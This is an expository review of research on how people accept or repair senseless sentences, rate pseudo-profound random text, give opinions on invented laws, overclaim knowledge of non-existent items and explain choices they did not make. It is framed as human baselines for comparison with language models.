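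Cong and Rayz also asked 24 people "Who made fewer sandwiches?" after sentences like these. People usually chose whoever came just before "did", even when the comparison was senseless and "none of the above" was an option. But even the normal sentences compare how many people made sandwiches, not how many sandwiches they made, so they don't tell us who made fewer. People still chose the plain plural, such as "Americans", 76% of the time after the normal sentences. The answers therefore show how readily people accept a question, but not how they understood the comparison.

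In Paape's experiment, people recognised faulty comparisons more often than faulty depth-charge sentences. Their most common judgement was that they understood the sentence but that it was incorrect. This kind of test also needs correct sentences for comparison, as another type of sentence shows. "The manuscript that the student who the catalog had confused was missing a page" lacks a verb, and people often called such sentences incorrect. But they did so about as often when the verb was present, so they were reacting to the tangled structure rather than the missing verb.

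### Contradictions in longer passages

Two sentences in a passage can each make sense even though they cannot both be true. To notice the conflict, a reader must remember the first while reading the second and compare them. Markman (1979) asked primary-school children to help judge whether short essays were easy to understand. In one essay, there was no light at the bottom of the ocean, but fish there recognised their food by its colour. Even many 12-year-olds found nothing wrong with essays like this.

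Adults also miss contradictions, sometimes in texts they are confident they have understood. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told readers to look for contradictions in short texts and to rate their own understanding. Even while searching, readers sometimes missed a contradiction and still rated their understanding highly. They called this an "illusion of knowing". A reader's feeling of having understood a text is therefore poor evidence that the text is consistent.

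Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave secondary-school students short texts, including one in which superconductivity required extreme cold in one sentence and heat in a later one. Students who missed a contradiction tended to leave out or change one of the conflicting statements when they recalled the text. Otero and Kintsch proposed that these readers gave too much weight to what they already believed or had read first, which suppressed the statement that conflicted with it.

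Baker and Wagner's experiments with false facts suggest that errors are harder to notice in passages than in single sentences. When people heard one sentence at a time and judged whether it was true, they caught 89% of the errors in main clauses and 81% of those in subordinate clauses. These rates are 9 and 12 percentage points higher than when people underlined errors in the short paragraphs described earlier. The true gap may be larger, because only the paragraph experiment excluded facts that people did not know. But the tasks also differed, so the paragraphs may not explain the whole difference.

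These rates do not measure how often readers miss contradictions. Readers can catch a false fact with general knowledge, but to catch a contradiction they have to remember what the text said. Cook (2000), in *The Moses Illusion in reading comprehension*, found that what the text said may be less available to readers than general knowledge. In her passages, a later phrase sometimes referred back to something by the wrong name. Reading times suggested that people missed this more often when the wrong name was closely related to the right one. While reading, they seemed to rely more on how the two things were related in general than on which one the passage had mentioned.

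### Shallow reading or sensible repair

On the "good-enough" account, one of the two main explanations of why people accept senseless sentences, people save effort by not working out everything a sentence means. They recognise the words, combine them into a plausible message, and stop once the result is good enough for their purpose. Someone who reads "The dog was bitten by the man" may think of a dog biting a man because that is the usual event, even though the sentence means that the man bit the dog.

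The noisy-channel account treats at least some of these misreadings as sensible. Speakers and writers make slips, so the words on a page are not always the ones they intended. A reader who sees "The mother gave the candle the daughter" can reasonably assume that the word "to" is missing. In the version of the theory that Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi published in 2013, the reader weighs two probabilities:

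P(intended sentence | sentence on the page) ∝ P(intended sentence) × P(sentence on the page | intended sentence)

The first term on the right is how likely a writer is to intend a given sentence. The second is how likely a slip is to turn that sentence into the one on the page. Suppose only one writer in a thousand would mean that a daughter was given to a candle, and writers omit "to" once in a hundred sentences. The literal reading then scores about 0.001 and the repaired reading about 0.01, so the repair is ten times more likely. If the repair required a slip that happened only once in ten thousand sentences, the literal reading would be ten times more likely.

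Gibson and colleagues' experiments followed this pattern. According to Zhang and colleagues, people repaired only about 5% of sentences such as "The girl was kicked by the ball", which could be "The girl kicked the ball" with two words added by mistake. They repaired about 70% of sentences such as "The cook baked a cake Lucy", which lacks only the word "for".

Zhang and colleagues think that people who read the head-injury sentence infer a slip from "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored." They tested both parts of the theory:

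- **What people would want to say.** Another group rated how much they agreed with the sensible message behind each sentence. Treating even trivial head injuries scored 6.61 out of 7, but abandoning even harmless artificial ingredients scored only 3.09. The more people agreed with the message, the more sense the faulty sentence seemed to make.
- **Which slips seem likely.** People rated a change from "so trivial as to" to "too trivial to" as more likely than the reverse (5.24 against 4.52 out of 7). In a further experiment, they also gave non-literal readings more often to faulty sentences that could have come from the more likely slip.

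However, agreement with the sensible message would also help a careless reader who was guessing at the meaning. The evidence about slips is more specific to the noisy-channel account, but it relies on people's intuitions about speech errors, not records of actual errors. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not yet explain why negation matters so much.

Paape's results are a more serious problem. Someone who consciously repaired the sentence should say that they understood it but that it was incorrect. This was the most common response to "The mother gave the candle the daughter", but not to depth-charge sentences, which most people called correct. People might still repair sentences without realising it, but Paape's statistical model that allowed for this predicted the responses less well than one in which shallow reading, conscious repair and rejection compete.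 A different model of unconscious repair might do better.

Fang (2023) objects in *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)’s Noisy-Channel Inference* that the experiments used isolated sentences with no real speaker whose intentions people could infer. Fang also points out that Gibson's theory assumes people see the words correctly, although readers often overlook swapped or repeated words. Levy had earlier proposed that readers are unsure what they have seen, in which case a misreading could arise from perception, without any judgement about what the writer meant.

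Some linguists argue that people understand the head-injury sentence correctly, because "too … to" has acquired a second meaning after "no". Zhang and colleagues reply that there is no independent evidence for this meaning in sentences without a negative. If the linguists are right, the rate of more than 75% measures ordinary knowledge of English. That possibility makes depth-charge sentences a risky human baseline. The survivors question is safer because nobody disputes that survivors are alive.

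The noisy-channel account works best when a small, common slip separates a senseless sentence from an obvious alternative. It may also explain the Russia sentence, but readers could repair that sentence in several ways. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, suggest that the speaker could mean that other people have been there more times than the speaker has, or that other people have been there and the speaker has not. The first meaning requires a repeatable event. This fits the finding that people accept such sentences more readily about repeatable actions, like using TikTok, than about actions people usually do once, like installing it.

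Repair could also explain the answers to the survivors question, since a speaker might say "survivors" when they mean "casualties". That slip would seem more likely after a plane crash, which often kills people, than after a bicycle crash. We therefore cannot tell from the detection rates whether people repaired the question or failed to notice the problem. Repair is a much weaker explanation when two equally plausible statements contradict each other, because the reader has no reason to think one is the slip rather than the other.

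The same person can use both strategies. Paape's participants who did logic problems before judging the sentences made fewer "get it, incorrect" judgements than those who did them afterwards. They more often accepted a sentence as correct or said they did not understand it. Paape suggests that they were mentally tired and avoided the effort of repairing sentences.

A human baseline should record separately whether people found a sensible meaning and whether they noticed the error. Someone who reports that a sentence is missing "to" and then explains what it was meant to say has not fallen for an illusion. Counting that person as misled would overstate how often people are misled and make a model that repaired the sentence without mentioning the error look better by comparison.

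## How much meaning people find in random text

A person who repairs "The mother gave the candle the daughter" recovers a message that some writer could have intended, but a sentence whose words a computer picked at random has no such message. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, measured how profound people find these random sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." The normal grammar matters because the same words in a jumbled order are obvious gibberish.

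The sentences came from two websites. One shuffles words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, who writes books on spirituality and alternative medicine. The other, the New Age Bullshit Generator, shuffles a list of profound-sounding words that its author, Seb Pearce, compiled. Participants read that the sentences came "from relevant websites" and that they should think about what each one might mean. They then rated how profound each sentence was, from 1 (not at all) through 2 (somewhat), 3 (fairly) and 4 (definitely) to 5 (very).

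Nobody told the participants that a computer had written some of the sentences, whereas most experiments on the Moses illusion warned people about faulty questions.

### The ratings

In the first study, 279 Canadian students gave ten random sentences an average rating of 2.6. About 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3, the middle of the scale, and only 18% gave one below 2. More than a third failed a check on whether they had read the instructions, but excluding these students made little difference.

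The other three studies used American online workers. The second added ten of Chopra's real tweets, which the researchers had picked for their vagueness. People rated these slightly higher than the random sentences (2.77 against 2.46), and those who rated one kind highly nearly always rated the other highly too. The third and fourth studies added motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and the third also added mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention".

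| Study | People | Random sentences | Motivational quotations | Mundane statements | Correlation with reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | – | – | −0.28 |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 | – | – | −0.34 |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72 (half were real tweets) | 3.05 | 1.44 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | 3.13 | – | −0.21 |

The last column shows how ratings of the random sentences (and the tweets, in the second and third studies) correlate with scores on a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. People who scored higher tended to give lower ratings. The first study also included the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has similar problems. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Ratings correlated at −0.33 with scores on this test and at −0.37 with scores on a vocabulary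 test. These links are real but modest, since even the vocabulary scores account for only about 14% of the variation in ratings.

The scale makes the headline figures hard to interpret. Only one of its five labels means the sentence is not profound, so a person who finds it faintly interesting has to call it "somewhat profound". About a quarter of the students averaged above 3 and four fifths averaged at least 2, and one could truthfully report either figure as the share who found the random sentences profound.

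### Finding everything profound, or failing to tell the difference

Someone may give random sentences high ratings because they find almost everything profound, or because they can't tell an empty sentence from a meaningful one. In signal detection theory, the first is a response bias and the second is low sensitivity. In Pennycook and colleagues' third study, 22 participants clearly had the bias. They gave unusually high ratings to the mundane statements, and they also rated the pseudo-profound ones higher than the other participants did.

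A score for random sentences alone cannot separate the two explanations. Suppose two people each judge 12 random sentences and 12 real quotations:

| | Random sentences called profound | Quotations called profound | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Second rater | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Here a hit means calling a real quotation profound, and a false alarm means calling a random sentence profound. The first rater cannot tell the two kinds apart at all, while the second does so fairly well. The second is also readier to call sentences profound in general (lower c). Judged by false alarms alone, the raters look equally gullible because each accepts seven random sentences, but the second would accept more than the first if it didn't discriminate better.

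Pennycook and colleagues measured how well people told quotations from pseudo-profound statements by subtracting each person's average rating of the statements from their average rating of the quotations. Better reasoners tended to have a larger difference in the third study (a correlation of 0.23), but in the fourth the correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant. It rose to 0.19 when the researchers left out people who knew of Chopra, who might have recognised the style.

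Bainbridge, Quinlan and colleagues (2018), in *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, blame the unbalanced scale for these mixed results. Someone who rates random sentences 2 ("somewhat profound") and quotations 5 gets a difference of 3, while someone who rates random sentences 1 and quotations 2 gets a difference of only 1, even though the second person rejected every random sentence. This criticism is fair only if a rating of 2 counts as being fooled, since the first person clearly distinguishes random sentences from quotations.

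Their own studies used a balanced scale, on which students agreed or disagreed, slightly or strongly, that each statement was profound.

| Students | Random sentences called profound | Quotations called profound | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 in Australia | 60.5% | 83.6% | 0.73 |
| 157 in Canada | 61.6% | 76.9% | 0.44 |

In both groups, students with higher Cognitive Reflection Test scores were better at telling the two kinds apart but no more or less inclined to call things profound. The direct link between reasoning and ratings of random sentences was weaker than in Pennycook and colleagues' studies, and not significant in the Australian group.

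The figure of about 60% is the closest measure to a miss rate for random sentences, and it is a better baseline than an average on the five-point scale for a model's yes-or-no judgements of the same sentences. The d′ values are far below the 1.4 to 1.5 that Kamas and colleagues' students achieved with Moses-type questions. But profundity is partly a matter of taste, and a student who is unmoved by "The creative adult is the child who survived" has not made a mistake. The low d′ values therefore reflect disagreement about the quotations as well as failure to spot the random sentences.

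### Whether a reader can be right to find meaning

Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objects that the researchers assumed the sentences were meaningless because a computer had written them. Dalton read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. She found it interesting, and still enjoyed it after learning that a computer had written it. In Buddhism, "phenomena" can refer to the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. So she had a sensible interpretation that most students would not have thought of.

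Dalton compares the sentences to Zen riddles and to John Cage's music, some of which Cage composed by chance. On this view, a sentence can prompt an insight that nobody put there, though the reader may need minutes or days of contemplation to reach it. One sentence, about a "quantum soup", had no such effect on Dalton. Dalton also suggests that the tests of reasoning and belief favour a Western, analytical way of thinking.

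In *It's still bullshit* (2016), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues reply that they use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of something produced without concern for the truth. The word describes how a sentence was produced, so a reader's interpretation can't change whether it applies. They had expected people to find meaning in the random sentences and set out to measure this. They also point out that people rated the human quotations higher on average, so the random sentences were less meaningful as a group.

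Pennycook and colleagues then tested an idea they drew from Dalton's argument. If people gave high ratings because they had constructed real meaning, reflective people should be better at it and give higher ratings, at least to the sentences that are easiest to interpret. The researchers compared the five highest-rated random sentences from their second study, such as "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth", with the five lowest-rated, such as "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity". Better reasoners gave lower ratings to both sets, and the link was stronger for the higher-rated set (−0.36 against −0.23).

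This is good evidence that high ratings do not usually come from careful thought. But it doesn't test Dalton's claim about long contemplation, because nobody in the study was asked to contemplate a sentence for more than a moment. The definition also doesn't establish that readers had a semantic illusion, because it concerns where a sentence came from, and a semantic illusion is a mistake by the reader. Somebody who gives the "wholeness" sentence a 4 because it reminds them of a Buddhist idea is mistaken only if they also think the writer meant it. To count illusions, researchers would have to ask people what each sentence means and whether they think a person wrote it.

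### Later studies

Most later research examines which people rate random sentences highly, rather than how often people accept nonsense. Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues combined 46 experiments in *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*. The experiments had more than 13,600 participants, mostly in Canada and the United States, according to Dolan (2025) in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*. Of the mental abilities examined, cognitive reflection had the strongest link with low ratings. But one of the most reliable findings was that people who rated random sentences highly also rated motivational quotations highly, so a general readiness to see profundity probably explains a good deal of the differences between people.

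The pattern also appears with statements from sources other than the two original websites. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*, had 672 people rate meaningless AI-generated statements and found that those with higher IQs tended to rate them as less profound (r = −0.28). The pattern extends to office jargon too. Fortune (2026) describes a scale that measures how much corporate buzzwords impress people, which the psychologist Shane Littrell built in four studies with 1,018 participants. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New study finds link between receptivity to "corporate bullshit" and weaker leadership*, reports that those who were more impressed did worse on measures of workplace leadership and decision-making.

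Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*, describes three studies in which thinking about their reasons made people less receptive to pseudo-profound statements, but not to scientific-sounding nonsense or fake news. This may be because readers can discover that a vague sentence is empty just by thinking about it, but need outside knowledge to reject a false news story.

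Dolan (2025), in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits*, reports that the people who are worst at spotting pseudo-profound statements often think they are better at it than others. Some of this overconfidence would be expected in any test, because the lowest scorers have the most room to overestimate themselves. Even so, readers' ratings of their own ability to spot nonsense can't replace a test of it.

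### Who is speaking

Pennycook and colleagues suggest that doubt about the source may be people's main protection against nonsense, and their participants had no reason to doubt the source. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. The statements came from the New Age Bullshit Generator, according to Scimex's *'Pseudo-profound bullsh*t' seems more credible*. In all 24 countries, people found the statements more credible when they were attributed to the scientist. This shows that the supposed author matters, but not how many people would believe the same statements with no name attached.

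The most famous study of authority and nonsense is the Dr Fox lecture of 1973. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly introduced an actor as an expert called Dr Fox and had him give a lively, funny but meaningless lecture on game theory and the education of doctors. Audiences that included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators rated the lecture very favourably. Naftulin and colleagues concluded that students' satisfaction might reflect little more than an illusion of having learned.

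Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study in 2014 with the original film. According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lecture*, they used university students and added a control group, which the original lacked. In some versions they removed the introduction that presented Dr Fox as an expert, reworded the questions negatively, or warned students about the tendency to agree with any statement. They also showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. The students rated the lecture favourably every time.

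Peer and Babad then asked the students whether they had learned anything, a question not included in the 1973 study. Almost all said that they had not. They had enjoyed the lecture without mistaking it for a meaningful one, so their favourable ratings are not evidence of a semantic illusion. The professionals in 1973 may still have been fooled. The question about learning may also have made the students think about the content for the first time.

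Discover describes a related experiment in which 207 students watched lectures that varied in liveliness and amount of content, then rated them and took a 26-question test. Ratings of the lively lectures did not reflect how much content they had. But students scored higher after lively lectures, so their enthusiasm was partly justified.

The study owed its own reputation partly to people's trust in sources. Kurtz reports that the researcher Mikhail Simkin wrote to 70 authors who had cited it, and that only five of the 48 who replied had seen the film. Babad had also cited the study before seeing the film, and he changed his mind about the study after watching it.

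### Meaningless mathematics

Technical language can lend authority without any famous name. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American online workers with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of research from two real abstracts. One was about food sharing among foragers, and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. For each person, one of the two abstracts ended with an extra sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The maths magazine Plus gives its equation:

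T<sub>PP</sub> = T<sub>0</sub> − fT<sub>0</sub>d<sub>f</sub>² − fT<sub>P</sub>d<sub>f</sub>

Eriksson had taken the equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for. People rated research quality from 0 to 100, and the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average.

| Field of degree | People | Change in rating with the equation |
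|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Only the increases in the last two rows are statistically significant, and 16 people with medical degrees are too few to show much either way. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

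For many of these readers, the error was probably not a semantic illusion. Someone who cannot follow the equation lacks the knowledge to reject it, and may reasonably assume that the researchers knew what they were doing. But readers need no mathematics to notice that the abstract has nothing to do with sequential effects. Eriksson's results are ratings of quality, which cannot show how many people noticed this and how many trusted the symbols. He also cites a similar study in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts, but not to neuroscientists.

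### Nonsense papers that editors accepted

As Eriksson recounts, the physicist Alan Sokal submitted a deliberately obscure and nonsensical paper to the cultural studies journal *Social Text*, which published it in 1996. In 2005, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that generates papers by filling sentence templates with random computing terms and adding graphs and references. A conference accepted one of its papers that year without reviewing it. By 2014, the computer scientist Cyril Labbé had found more than 120 generated papers in published conference proceedings.

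A single hoax shows that editors can accept a paper that makes no sense, but it provides almost no information about how often they do. If a hoaxer sends one nonsense paper to one randomly chosen journal and the journal accepts it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of journals that would do the same runs from 2.5% to 100%. Real hoaxes are even less informative, because hoaxers choose targets they expect to fool and we seldom hear about failed attempts. The 120 generated papers have a similar weakness, since nobody knows how many others reviewers rejected.

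An acceptance also isn't enough to tell us why the editors accepted the paper. They may have read it and thought it made sense, trusted the author's credentials, or not read it at all. Only the first could be a semantic illusion, and only if the editors knew enough to recognise the nonsense. To compare two fields, researchers would need to send many nonsense papers to randomly chosen journals in both, along with sound papers to measure false alarms, and count every acceptance and rejection.

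## How people answer questions that have no answer

The Public Affairs Act of 1975 never existed, so people asked about repealing it can only admit that they know nothing about it or make up an opinion. Those who say they want it repealed are closer to confabulating than to falling for a semantic illusion like the Moses question, where people overlook a wrong word. They are in the same position as a model that has to answer a question about a book nobody wrote.

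### Opinions about laws that never existed

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati invented the Public Affairs Act to find out how many people would give an opinion on it. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports that 33% of a Cincinnati-area sample took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real bills, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, which were so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them. Between 26% and 31% offered an opinion.

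Some published figures are much higher. A 1951 book reported that 70% of the public had a view on a "Metallic Metals Act", but Sturgis and Smith (2010) note in *Fictitious issues revisited* that Schuman and Presser found this story to be apocryphal.

Sturgis and Smith asked people in Britain whether they supported one of two invented bills, a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill. Only 15% took a side on the first and 11% on the second, but another fifth to a quarter chose "neither support nor oppose", an option the American researchers had not offered. They suspect that many people chose it to avoid admitting ignorance. Counting those answers as opinions would raise the British figures to about a third, close to the American ones. The interviewers told people who said "don't know" that the bill did not exist but, to spare embarrassment, did not tell those who had given an opinion.

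YouGov later repeated the question about the Public Affairs Act in Britain. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 18% gave an opinion, split evenly for and against repeal. YouGov told some people that politicians from one party wanted to repeal the act. Among Labour voters who heard nothing about the parties, 12% supported repeal and 11% opposed it. Among those who heard that some Conservatives wanted repeal, 10% supported it and 24% opposed it. Among those who heard that some Labour politicians wanted it, 19% were in favour and 4% against. These subgroups were small, but the pattern suggests that people use whatever clues the question gives them.

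### Guessing at a meaning or picking at random

The political scientist Philip Converse thought that many people without an opinion choose an answer at random, as if flipping a coin in their heads. Schuman and Presser proposed instead that people guess what the law is about and then give their honest view of that. Smith sets out the reasoning of someone who supports the Monetary Control Act:

- I support programmes to curb inflation.
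- The Monetary Control Act is a programme to curb inflation.
- So I support the Monetary Control Act.

The second step is a guess based on the act's name, and it is wrong because the act was about regulating banks. Smith thinks other people blindly pick an answer to hide their ignorance, and that a few confuse the law with a real one.

Sturgis and Smith found some evidence that people guess what a bill is about. Labour supporters were more likely to support the Agricultural Trade Bill, perhaps because they thought it concerned aid and debt relief for poor countries, which was in the news. People who said they were interested in politics were also more likely to give an opinion, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first. People who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to give one, though this was clear for only one of the two bills.

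Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, doubt that people think carefully about questions that have no answer. They asked 1,288 people in Germany whether their opinion of various organisations, six of them invented, was mostly positive or mostly negative. People took about three seconds on average to respond to an invented one, and those who responded faster were more likely to give an opinion. The organisation's name also made a large difference. Without a "don't know" option, 86% gave an opinion of the "Environmental Court", but only 40% gave one of the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name doesn't indicate what it does.

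Andersen and colleagues conclude that people do pick up clues from the name, but quickly and with little effort. The evidence from response times is fairly weak. Each extra second that someone took, compared with their own average, lowered the chance that they gave an opinion by only about one percentage point. People who wanted to skip a question may also have needed time to realise that they could, because nothing on the screen indicated this.

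### What a "don't know" option changes

In the American surveys, the share of people who gave an opinion fell from about a third to about a tenth when interviewers began by asking whether they had one. Andersen and colleagues tested a simpler change by showing half of their participants a "don't know" button, while the other half could only skip the question.

| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion without the button | Gave an opinion with the button |
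|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 40% | 8% |

When people had a button that let them decline, the average share who invented an opinion fell from about 66% to 30%. But nearly two thirds of those with the button still gave an opinion of the Environmental Court. A plausible name seems to make people feel they know enough to answer.

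A "don't know" option also attracts people who do have views. Smith reports that on ordinary survey questions it typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. In American election surveys from 1956 and 1960, between a third and two fifths of the people who did not take a side were undecided rather than without an opinion. To test whether the option improves answers, researchers therefore also have to ask about real things and count how many sound answers it removes. An instruction that tells a model to admit ignorance needs the same test.

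An "I don't know" button changes human rates so much that a rate is not much use unless we know whether people had one. A model that may say "I don't know" should be compared with people who had the button. If a test forces the model to choose between "positive" and "negative", the figures in the middle column are a closer comparison, although those people could still skip the question.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

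People who give an opinion of the fictitious Environmental Court might just be expressing a liking for the environment, but saying they have heard of it is a factual claim. Psychologists call it "overclaiming" when people claim to know something that doesn't exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) measured this by asking people to rate their familiarity with 150 names, events, books, scientific terms and products, 30 of them invented, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

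In the first study, 137 Canadian students claimed at least some familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. If claims of familiarity count as hits for real items and false alarms for invented ones, these averages give a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 0.4. The students were therefore fairly reluctant to claim familiarity and poor at telling real items from invented ones.

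The figure of 25% counts even a rating of 1, which may mean only that a name seems vaguely familiar. The researchers had made the invented items sound plausible, so some of these low ratings were probably honest, but others may have been attempts to impress. In the third study, 76 students first answered honestly and then tried to make a good impression. They overclaimed more the second time, even though the researchers had told them that some items did not exist. Such deliberate exaggeration isn't confabulation, which excludes the intent to deceive. In another study, warning students that some items did not exist made them less ready to claim familiarity.

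Separating accuracy from readiness to claim knowledge also shows that different people do badly on each. Students who were better at telling real items from invented ones scored higher on an intelligence test. Paulhus and Harms also found this link in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*. Students who more readily claimed familiarity with all items scored higher on narcissism. However, Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2017) argue in *Openness to (reporting) experiences that we never had* that overclaiming may come from the knowledge that curious people accumulate, rather than from self-promotion. Someone who has read widely knows more real names that an invented one could resemble.

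*Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2019) is a much larger study of overclaiming, based on answers from 40,550 pupils in nine English-speaking countries who took the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds in 2012. The pupils rated how well they knew 16 mathematical terms, three of which were invented: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction".

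Boys overclaimed more than girls in all nine countries, and pupils from richer families overclaimed more than those from poorer ones. Canadian and American pupils scored highest and Scottish pupils lowest. Overclaimers were also more confident about their skills. Of the quarter of pupils who overclaimed most, about two thirds thought they could work out a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% of the quarter who overclaimed least. Overclaimers were still more confident when Jerrim and colleagues compared pupils with similar test results from the same school.

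Careless answering probably does not explain these results. Pupils who overclaimed a lot reported the same effort on the test (7.6 out of 10) as those who did not, and missed school about as often. But "proper number" sounds much like "proper fraction", which is a real term, so some pupils may have honestly confused the two.

Jerrim and colleagues compare groups on a standardised scale, on which the average pupil in a country scores zero by definition. These scores show which groups overclaim more, but not how often pupils claimed to know the invented terms, so they cannot be compared with a model's rate. The 25% from Paulhus and colleagues can be compared with a model's rate if the model rates its familiarity on the scale they used.

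### Questions that make no sense

The question "Is red heavier than yellow?" cannot have an answer if its words have their usual meanings, unlike a question about the Public Affairs Act, an invented law that could exist. In a small study published in 1980, Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked children of five and seven this question and others like it, such as "Is milk bigger than water?" The children almost always answered. Hughes and Grieve argued that they were trying to make sense of the questions by supplying their own context, much as adults do with the name of an invented law. Chris Pratt asked adults such questions in 1990 and found that they often tried to answer too.

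It is hard to say how many of these answers were mistakes. "Heavier" could refer to how the colours look, which would make "yes" a reasonable opinion. A child also has good reason to assume that an adult's question makes sense, and an adult in an experiment may decide to play along. The cooperation objection to the Moses illusion therefore applies here too, and it is harder to dismiss because nobody had told these people to reject faulty questions.

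Amanda Waterman, Mark Blades and Christopher Spencer showed in 2000 that the form of the question matters a great deal. Most of the five- to eight-year-olds they tested answered nonsense yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a jumper angrier than a tree?" But when the question was open, so that the children had to supply the content of the answer themselves, most said that they did not know or did not understand.

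When the children were allowed to explain their answers, it became clear that many who had said "no" were rejecting the question. A child who says that a jumper is not angrier than a tree because jumpers do not get angry has understood that the question makes no sense. Counting every "no" as an attempt to answer therefore exaggerates how often children accept nonsense. Researchers who put nonsense questions to language models have to avoid the same mistake, since a model may also say "no" and then explain what is wrong with the question.

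These studies show that a yes-or-no format makes it easy to respond without inventing anything, and that researchers should ask people what they meant before deciding they were fooled. The studies do not provide a usable rate for adults.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

People also invent answers about themselves. In Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's stockings study (1977), 52 shoppers chose among four identical pairs, and the share choosing each pair rose from left to right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%). Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

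Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) object that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced their choice. If they inspected the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless it seemed worse than the one before, they would usually end up with a pair on the right, but they would have chosen it by comparing quality, as they said. Position would matter only because it determined the order of the comparisons. The shoppers were still wrong if they said that one pair was softer.

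Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by asking people to explain a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

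People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of the 354 trials analysed. The figure rises to 26% if we include trials where people said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other trials, people usually explained why they preferred the face in their hand, and some mentioned details that only that face had. One man said he preferred blondes, though he had chosen a woman with dark hair. Johansson and colleagues call this "choice blindness".

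People make two errors in these trials. They fail to notice that the photograph is the wrong one, and then they give a reason for a choice they did not make. The 74% of swaps that went unnoticed measures only the first error. Some reasons, such as liking the woman's smile, may have been the real reasons for the original choice. Others may have described the face in front of the speaker, which would make them accurate descriptions but wrong explanations of the choice.

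When asked afterwards, most of the people who had reported nothing unusual believed they would notice such a swap if someone tried it on them. This makes it less likely that they had noticed the swap but did not want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake, though some may have. The stakes were also low, since nobody lost anything by defending the wrong photograph.

The researchers compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they gave for swapped ones, and found no clear difference in emotion, specificity or certainty. Listeners therefore could not have used confidence or detail to tell which explanations were for real choices. This result is more relevant to AI than the detection rate, because people often judge a model's answer by its confidence and detail.

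### How far this resembles a model's fabricated answer

A person who backs the Monetary Control Act and a model that describes a non-existent book both produce a plausible answer from the words of the question. How often people do this depends heavily on how easy it is to decline and how suggestive the wording is. Jerrim and colleagues also cite experiments by John Petrocelli (2018), in which people made up more when they felt obliged to have an opinion and less when they expected to have to justify it.

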